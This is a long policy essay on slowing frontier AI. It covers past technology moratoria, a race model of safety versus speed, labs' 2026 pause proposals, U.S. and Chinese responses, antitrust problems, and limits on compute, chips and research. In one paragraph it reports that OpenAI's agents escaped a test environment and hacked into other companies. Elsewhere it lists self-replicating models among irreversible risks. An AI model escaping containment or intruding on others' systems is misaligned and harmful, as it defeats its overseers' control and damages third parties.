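In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett argued that technology moratoria tend either to end soon or to become lasting bans. His examples of short moratoria are the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, a partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013, and the US pause on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) in 2014. His examples of lasting bans include the end of above-ground nuclear tests and the bans in many countries on human cloning and heritable changes to human genes.

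These examples are too few to estimate odds from, and "soon" is a loose description of the gain-of-function pause, which lasted three years. But they do suggest some reasons why restrictions last.

Restrictions differ in whether anybody can meet a condition for ending them. OpenAI answered the Italian regulator's complaints. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic promised the government early access to future models. Biologists agreed on safety precautions for recombinant DNA within a year. People who oppose human cloning mostly object to cloning itself, so better precautions wouldn't satisfy them.

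Matthew Barnett expected an AI pause to be extended by default because nobody can prove that an advanced system is safe. The June order is a partial counterexample, since the government accepted a better safeguard instead of proof. But the government was worried about only one technique. If a government stopped frontier training because it feared losing control of AI, no company could fix the problem in two weeks.

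Rivals also affect whether a restriction lasts. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. A treaty in 1963 brought a lasting ban on tests above ground. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany planned a three-month moratorium but ended up shutting its nuclear power stations for good, although other countries kept theirs. Foreign power stations don't threaten Germany's security as a rival's weapons tests might. Governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a security matter, so a national halt to training would probably resemble the test moratorium and be just as fragile if a rival carried on.

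A restriction can also stay in force after it has stopped working. Bush's stem cell policy lasted until President Obama reversed it in March 2009, about two years after American research output had recovered.

The opposite happened in 2026, when the order ended and government control over releases grew. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. The Center for American Progress calls the result an emerging system of de facto licensing. Matthew Barnett saw a similar pattern in American nuclear power, where building a new plant is legal but strict regulation has helped keep capacity almost flat since 1990. Licensing that doesn't cover training and experiments could likewise delay AI releases for years without slowing development.

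## How rival states and firms respond to a slowdown

Whoever builds the first very powerful AI system may gain a lasting advantage, whereas foreign biologists had no decisive prize to win by overtaking the Americans in stem cell research. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a small mathematical model to study how careful developers would be in a race for such an advantage.

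### Teams that trade safety for speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI works equals its safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

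In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. They call e "enmity". It is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins, and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.7 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. Each team values its own working AI at 1 and its rival's at 0.2 (e = 0.8). If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.2, and the follower can win with any safety level below 0.3. Winning with a level just under 0.3 is worth almost 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2). So the follower cuts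 its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own in reply.

This continues until the follower no longer gains by undercutting. If Δ is the size of the lead and s is the leader's safety level, that point is:

s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

The leader in the example ends up with a safety level of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so it wins with a 75% chance of disaster. Doubling its lead or halving the enmity would raise that level to 0.5.

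The table gives the chance of disaster in a few other cases. I calculated these from the paper's formulas, which average over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
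| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always increases the danger, and more teams usually do. The danger falls as µ rises, because skill then matters more than taking risks. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. In the first row, such a team could raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points by cutting its safety level by 0.1. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and the cut adds a 10% risk of disaster to those wins, which cancels the gain. A team that knows its rival is just behind has more reason to cut safety.

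### When one side's restraint helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team adjusts its safety level in response to the others. But under a national slowdown, a law could fix the leader's safety level whatever its rivals did. The paper doesn't cover this case, but its payoffs are enough to work it out. The lead is again 0.2 and the enmity 0.8.

| Leader's fixed safety level | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
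|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Leader | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.3 | Follower | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | Follower | 0.3 | 70% |
| 1 | Follower | 0.8 | 20% |

A little restraint is the leader's worst policy in this example. At a safety level of 0.3, the leader is too slow to win, but the follower still has to drop nearly all its precautions to pass it. If the leader chooses complete safety, the follower can win at a safety level of 0.8.

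Stepping aside like this lowers the leader's own payoff from 0.25 to 0.16, so a leader would need some other reason to do it. With a smaller lead of 0.1 and a lower enmity of 0.5, the leader does better by stepping aside, which is worth 0.45 to it, than by racing, which is worth 0.2. If the enmity is 1, stepping aside is worth nothing, and the leader will race however dangerous the race is. Much of the disagreement about a unilateral slowdown is about how bad it would be to lose the race.

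A third team can undo the benefit. Suppose it is 0.05 behind the follower. Once the leader steps aside, the other two race each other, and the formula gives the new front-runner a safety level of about 0.06. The chance of disaster is then 94%, higher than if the leader had kept racing. So one company's restraint may do harm when it has several close competitors, while a country that restrained all its leading companies at once would have a better chance of doing good. But China also has several laboratories close together, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and they would keep racing one another after the Americans stopped unless the Chinese government intervened.

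Rivals also have to be able to see the restraint, because a follower that doesn't believe the leader has slowed down has no reason to relax. This complicates the paper's finding about information. Knowing a rival's precautions can make a race safer, but an inspector who checks them will probably also learn about the rival's capabilities, and that knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous.

The model leaves out money and disagreement about the risk. A follower in the model gains nothing by finishing earlier than it has to, but a real company earns more by releasing an AI system sooner. It may also think the technology is much safer than the leader does. In either case, it might use the leader's restraint to gain ground, so the 20% in the table is probably far too optimistic.

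### What the laboratories proposed in 2026

American AI companies come close to knowing one another's capabilities because they publish benchmark results for their models. Their leads over one another are small. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a way to pause in coordination with others, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

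In *When AI builds itself*, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's policy research group, argues that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. It would change who the front-runner is without starting the wider public discussion that the Institute wants. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. Somebody would also have to decide what starts and ends the pause. Anthropic expects that, if such a system existed, the company would slow down or pause when others near the frontier verifiably did so too.

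Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) takes the release as a sign that leading companies won't slow down voluntarily. Outlook Business reported that the AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take". The release was consistent with what the company had offered, since nobody else had agreed to stop. But Anthropic gives up nothing by making an offer whose conditions nobody can yet meet, so the offer is weak evidence of what it would do if they were met.

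In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It doesn't ask anybody to slow down yet. Its central argument is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

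The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. The statement is good evidence that people in the industry want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence of how many would use it.

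OpenAI paused its own model training for a while that summer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was forced to do so after its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. A developer can therefore decide to stop alone after a serious failure in its own systems, but stopping because of a future risk is a different decision.

### One unilateral step and two coordinated ones

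*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

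Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He considers current models extremely informative and believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the common objection that nobody would know what to do with the time gained from a slowdown.

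The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives slightly more reason for hope, because in it a team with a large enough lead, or little enough enmity toward its rivals, will choose complete safety without any agreement. But American companies have neither large leads nor much trust in one another.

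Their behavior that autumn fits the prisoner's dilemma fairly well. Two months after the essay, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as the year before.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a company's three-month lead over its nearest rival, but less than a sixth of a country's nine-month lead.

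The company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. According to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company finished such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would cover about 12% of the cycle, and a 60- to 90-day wait would cover half to three-quarters of it. The company could keep using its previous model during the wait, so its research would slow by less than these percentages.

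On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested measure is perplexity, the prediction score that Pachocki had published for OpenAI's models.

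Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later. He published Anthropic's figures on the same measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that companies could easily game the measure. A limit on perplexity would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which the score leaves out. This is a serious problem for any such agreement, because companies that can't agree on how to measure capability can't tell whether a rival has kept to a limit, and each has a reason to assume that its rivals have exceeded it.

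### How Washington and Beijing answered

US House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium three days after Amodei's September essay. "We will lose our edge to China," he said, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He considered this a serious matter of national security, and he also opposed an international agency to regulate AI. But he did not object to companies slowing down by themselves, saying, "If they want to slow it down, they should." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to answer for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

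David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had been harsher about Anthropic's call in June. He accused the company of warning about the end of humanity while racing ahead, and of asking the government "to save us from... you". Some politicians were more sympathetic. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed the July letter and called for mandatory rules.

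In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, Qi (2026) wrote that both sides of the American debate over slowing AI wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the newspaper that the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the slowdown talk by warning that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI.

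*Global Times* has an obvious interest in this reading, but Amodei's proposals give it some support. He wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation by Chinese laboratories, as well as talks with China. To Beijing, that can look like a request to accept permanent second place. Fudan University's more careful analysis raises practical problems, noting that laboratories can train models secretly in private data centres, and that eight American technology firms agreed in May to put their AI on classified military networks, where foreign inspectors are unlikely to get access.

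The Fudan analysis also objects that no pause could cover all the thousands of startups, university groups and open-source developers working on AI. This matters less for a race to the frontier, because most of these groups can't train a frontier model. Someone with a gaming GPU is better seen as a possible source of ideas for all the teams than as another team. The objection does matter for an agreement that restricts research as well as training, since nobody could verify what happens on GPUs in people's homes.

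We cannot tell from this commentary what Chinese laboratories would do if the Americans slowed down. The talks between Trump and Xi Jinping are a little more informative. After they met in September, the White House announced an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Axios reported at the time that the two governments had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

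The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

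These accounts mention no inspections and no limits on training, chips or research. A hotline could keep an accident from turning into a crisis, and regular talks might reduce mistrust. But neither government could use them to confirm that the other had slowed down. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much stronger agreement, also led by the United States and China, with verification as a key part.

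### The case for going first

The simplest argument for acting first is that a leader can do so and still win. In the race model, a leader can raise its safety level to Δ/e without losing, so taking fewer precautions than this adds unnecessary risk. But the size of the lead is hard to know, and estimates of how far China trails range from a few months to a year and a half.

Anthropic wants the leader to have more room for caution. Its 2028 policy paper argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Export controls that keep China further behind would increase Δ, but they may also increase e, judging by the reaction in *Global Times*. If the controls doubled both numbers, the leader would have no more room for caution than before.

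By delaying its own work, a company can also show that it is sincere about wanting a slowdown. A company that only calls for one may be trying to hold back its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay. A six-week delay is more convincing because an insincere company would be less willing to accept it. It would be more convincing still if outsiders could confirm the delay, which is one purpose of the embedded evaluators.

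Amodei believes rivals often copy good practices. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the policy. This is his account of his own company, so it needs outside support.

The clearest evidence that rivals may follow one company's example is the spread of outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to using them in September, and later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Anthropic's example may have helped, but so may the OpenAI incident in July, which caused widespread alarm. Letting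 in auditors is also much cheaper than delaying a model, and no rival is known to have delayed one because Anthropic did.

Slowing down could also take pressure off followers, as in the example where the follower won at a safety level of 0.8. American companies often justify their speed by pointing to China, and if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies could no longer justify their own speed the same way. Chinese companies would also be less able to hurry if their progress depends partly on American models, as *America First* suggests. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has yet observed either in AI.

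### Influence, investment and people who leave

A developer that slows down may lose its influence over the rest of the field. Amodei says his strategy of leading by example works best for the company in front, because it has more influence over the others. He admits that being in front also speeds up the field. Anthropic similarly argues that countries in the lead can shape the rules and norms for AI. A country that fell behind could still regulate the models sold to its own people, but it would have less to offer in negotiations.

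How much this loss matters again depends on e. Amodei thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. If he is right, politicians who treat second place as a catastrophe are making the race more dangerous than necessary.

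Investors could also lose a lot. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure will reach as much as 2.5% of US output in 2027. AI stocks fell in the days after the September calls for restraint, and Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its six-week delay, according to Parekh. One morning of trading is weak evidence, and other news may have affected the price, but investors don't seem to have punished a short delay by one company. They would react differently to a halt that left billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

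No country has banned frontier training, so there is little direct evidence on whether companies would move abroad in response. Computing work does move, since Chinese companies responded to export controls by renting chips in other countries. Research seems to have moved less after the US restricted stem cell work, when foreign laboratories didn't make up for the missing American research.

An American AI company would find it hard to leave the United States to escape a slowdown. It couldn't take its data centres with it, and it would have to find enough power and buildings elsewhere. The US government could also refuse export licences for the chips it needed there. A smaller country has much less power to stop companies from moving their training abroad. If Britain or France capped training at home, a laboratory there could keep its offices and rent American chips over the internet.

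Researchers can switch to foreign employers more easily than companies can move data centres abroad. A researcher whose project has ended could work for a foreign laboratory, perhaps remotely, and test small ideas on her own gaming GPU. Her new employer would gain her knowledge of past experiments, including unpublished failures, which could matter more than the tests she runs on the GPU. Nobody has measured how many researchers would do this, and some would surely stay because they agreed with the restriction.

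### Antitrust law

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem that a company acting alone doesn't. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, because customers can end up paying more for less. A court might see an agreement to hold back better models that way, even if everyone involved wanted to prevent a disaster.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. On 18 September, less than a week after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. The companies had announced no joint limit by then, so public statements alone can create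 a legal risk, whether or not the claim has merit.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argues that safety talks should take a different form. Altman said that safety work needn't wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. Such guidance seems a sensible compromise for sharing safety research or reporting incidents. But it might not be enough to protect an agreement on when to train or release models, which is much closer to what antitrust law is meant to prevent.

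Johnson's advice that companies should slow down if they want to is therefore harder to follow than it sounds. A company can slow down alone and fall behind, or agree with its competitors to slow down and risk more lawsuits. If Congress imposed the same limit on all American companies, they would not need such an agreement and none would fall behind another, but they could still fall behind companies in China.

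## What one country would have to control

To put the same limit on every American AI company, Congress would have to choose something officials can measure. It could limit training runs, new data centres, chip sales, the chips people already own, research, or the use of finished models. The government has the most power over training runs and data centres, because they are large, expensive and on its territory, and the least over research and finished models, which people can copy.

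### Large training runs

Several laws already apply specifically to large training runs. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models...* (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents. The biggest of these developers must also publish a safety framework. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025.

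None of these laws slows AI directly, because none limits how much compute a developer may use. A government could reuse their definitions for a cap, but it would need a way to check compliance. Ansari points out that regulators currently rely on developers' self-reported figures. Cloud companies' billing records would be an easy check, because they already show which chips a customer used and for how long. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million hours of H100 time at half the rated speed, which would be obvious on any bill.

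Gaming GPUs hardly matter at this scale. One RTX 5090 at half speed would take 3,000 years to reach the EU threshold.

But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, so more developers cross the threshold each year, and some experts want the EU to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP. That makes sense for a law that supervises the biggest companies. A slowdown that tries to keep some capability out of reach would have to lower the threshold, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they reduce it by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 needs about 10²⁴ in 2026.

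*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the threshold whenever a model matches earlier test results with less compute. This seems sensible, but each reduction brings the threshold closer to what ordinary people's hardware can do.

### New data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the main American proposal for a building halt, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, in March 2026. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, on sharing the economic gains with workers, and on the effects of data centres on utility bills, the environment and local communities.

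The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Twenty megawatts can power about 14,000 H100s, including their servers and cooling. Existing sites could keep running the chips they have, but presumably couldn't replace them with faster ones, because the ban includes upgrades. This is close to the freeze the AI Futures forecasters modelled.

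The bill also tries to stop data centres from moving abroad. It would ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have them, so the ban would hit allies as well as China. A unilateral halt would be more effective with this ban than if it only restricted building at home, but the ban would also cost American chip companies most of their foreign data-centre sales. It couldn't affect chips that are already abroad or that China makes for itself.

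Gaming GPUs would stay on sale. The 20-megawatt limit is enough to power nearly 35,000 RTX 5090s, so no household would come near it. Researchers would hardly need gaming GPUs while existing data centres stayed open to experiments. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, but the quarterly reports the bill requires cover things like water, electricity, noise and jobs. They needn't include how many chips a site has or what those chips compute.

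The moratorium is not law. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House version went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, remained firmly opposed in November. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and two weeks later a group of them called for Congress to pass the bill. Republican Senator Josh Hawley also wants a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But the bill expires with the current Congress in early January, so its supporters would have to introduce it again and then get past President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres.

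Much of the support for the moratorium has little to do with how fast AI advances. In Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), Representative Chellie Pingree complains about energy prices, the strain on the grid, and dirty air and water. A company that brought its own clean power might satisfy many voters with these concerns. The moratorium could therefore both pass and end more easily than a cap on training, for reasons unrelated to safety.

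### Chip sales

If the United States slowed down alone, the delay would depend partly on how many American chips reached its rivals. The Chip Security Act would make exported AI chips easier to trace. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a later version to the annual defence bill. His text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips sent abroad. This could be a regular audit, a signed statement from an American company that all its chips are accounted for, or a location check over the internet. In a location check, the chip responds to a signal from a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within ten milliseconds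 must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

The location check is the part companies dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could carry out the rules. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. The June text keeps the cost down by ruling out kill switches and any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, so the government could learn that a chip had gone missing but couldn't turn it off.

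Chip tracking came close to becoming law in December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released a defence bill with new tracking requirements (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

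The June text would not help enforce a slowdown inside the United States, because it exempts every chip there. It also exempts every product not designed or marketed for AI data centres. An H100 in Texas would therefore not need a tracker, and neither would an RTX 5090 in any country.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* goes further, suggesting always-on location checks for the next generation of AI chips and limits on direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. Limiting sales would keep chips where inspectors can find them, but universities and startups would then depend on a few cloud companies. Some would probably buy gaming cards instead, unless the government restricted those too.

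### Chips already in use

Controls on new sales don't affect the chips that already exist, which amount to 20 million H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for these chips. All four lead researchers, including Peter Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt that could last decades.

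The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold and low enough to have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would find the chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

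To convert the limit into gaming cards, we can multiply 16 by the ratio of the two chips' speeds from NVIDIA's figures:

16 × 1,979 / 419 = 75.6

It takes 76 RTX 5090s to exceed the limit. That number changes if the agreement measures something other than training speed.

| Measure | RTX 5090s needed to match 16 H100s | RTX 4090s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 76 | 96 |
| Score under US export rules | 38 | 48 |
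| Memory | 40 | 54 |

Gaming cards do better on the export score because it counts their fastest arithmetic, which is less precise than most training requires. Byrnes's lower speed figure for the RTX 4090, which excludes its matrix-multiplication units, would give about 190 cards in the first row. The memory figures matter because Barnett mentions a memory limit as one possible response to decentralised training. That limit would roughly halve the number of gaming cards that people could keep together without monitoring.

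One home computer is far below the limit on any of these measures. An RTX 5090 at half speed would take three years to do 10²² FLOP and 300 years to do 10²⁴. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about two weeks to do 10²² FLOP and about four years to do 10²⁴, so the limit on clusters roughly matches the limits on training.

Few people would have 76 RTX 5090s at home. The cards would have cost about $150,000 at their launch price of $1,999 each, and would cost about $500,000 at the November 2026 price of $6,599. Together they would draw 44 kilowatts, as much as thirty electric heaters. An esports arena might have that many, though, and it could exceed the limit even if nobody there had ever trained a model.

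The agreement's limit is much stricter than past rules. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports only on clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s with fast internal networks. That threshold is equivalent to 480,000 RTX 5090s, about 6,000 times the agreement's limit.

One government could impose the stricter limit on its own territory, but enforcing it would be a considerable burden. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first, which would worry companies with trade secrets. Meters built into chips could eventually do some of the inspectors' work more cheaply, and one design would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. But Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop the meters and another four years before enough chips had them. If work began in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2032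 and the end of 2034, long after Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder.

Scher and colleagues also consider the objection that governments needn't look for old chips because new ones will soon outnumber them. They answer that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is right for data-centre chips, because a few thousand missing H100s could train a strong model. It would also apply to gaming cards if their owners could pool them efficiently, but searching for 150 million cards is hardly feasible.

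### Research

A cap on training can't stop people from finding better methods. All the experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/250 of the level at which monitoring would begin. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. They say they are "not excited" about this but see no alternative.

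Their first reason is that methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the largest safe cluster shrinks just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single RTX 5090 within four years, or in less than two if methods improved tenfold a year. They also worry about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress. Gundlach's experiments suggest a larger gain in big runs. Finally, somebody might invent a kind of AI that needs far less hardware from the start.

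Limits on AI research would be easier to enforce because few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them worldwide. Officials could interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Because enforcement would focus on people rather than graphics cards, it wouldn't matter much that an experiment on a gaming GPU looks like any other use of the card.

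Restrictions on AI research would take away researchers' freedom to work on and publish certain ideas, and an American ban on publication would face a First Amendment challenge. A country acting alone would also gain little, because laboratories elsewhere would continue to publish and its own companies could read the results. Barnett adds that rules for human researchers will be much less effective once AI systems can do the research.

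### Finished models

A government can quickly withdraw a model that runs on a company's servers, as the Anthropic order showed in June, but not one that people have already downloaded.

Barnett explains that training is easier to control because a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model, but somebody else can run it on a few. The parameters of the best open models take up about a terabyte. Such a model would fit on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, which has 1.28 terabytes of memory, or on 32 RTX 5090s, less than half the number that the agreement would allow.

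Deleting a dangerous model might not help either. During training, developers spread copies over many chips and save the model repeatedly. Even an honest company couldn't prove to a foreign government that it had deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that governments have to act before anyone trains such a model.

Both proposals would let people keep using today's models, so people would lose much less than under a ban on AI. This works only if today's models are safe enough. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. METR found that AI probably contributed much of the recent speedup at Anthropic, so the best models may already be close to meeting that definition. If a model that met it became small enough to run on a gaming card, a government that wanted to control its use would have to monitor home computers.

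### What governments could not get back

*The Closing Window* lists 15 changes that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| How hard to reverse | Changes |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued improvement in methods; new approaches that need less training compute; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of a model that can survive and spread without people |
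| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; public dependence on AI; changes in world politics |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; companies' political influence; refusal of international inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern makes sense because the changes in the top row mostly consist of information. Once many people have a method or a copy of a model, nobody can take it back, whereas a government can still reverse a decision on inspections. Barnett says nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he recommends acting early.

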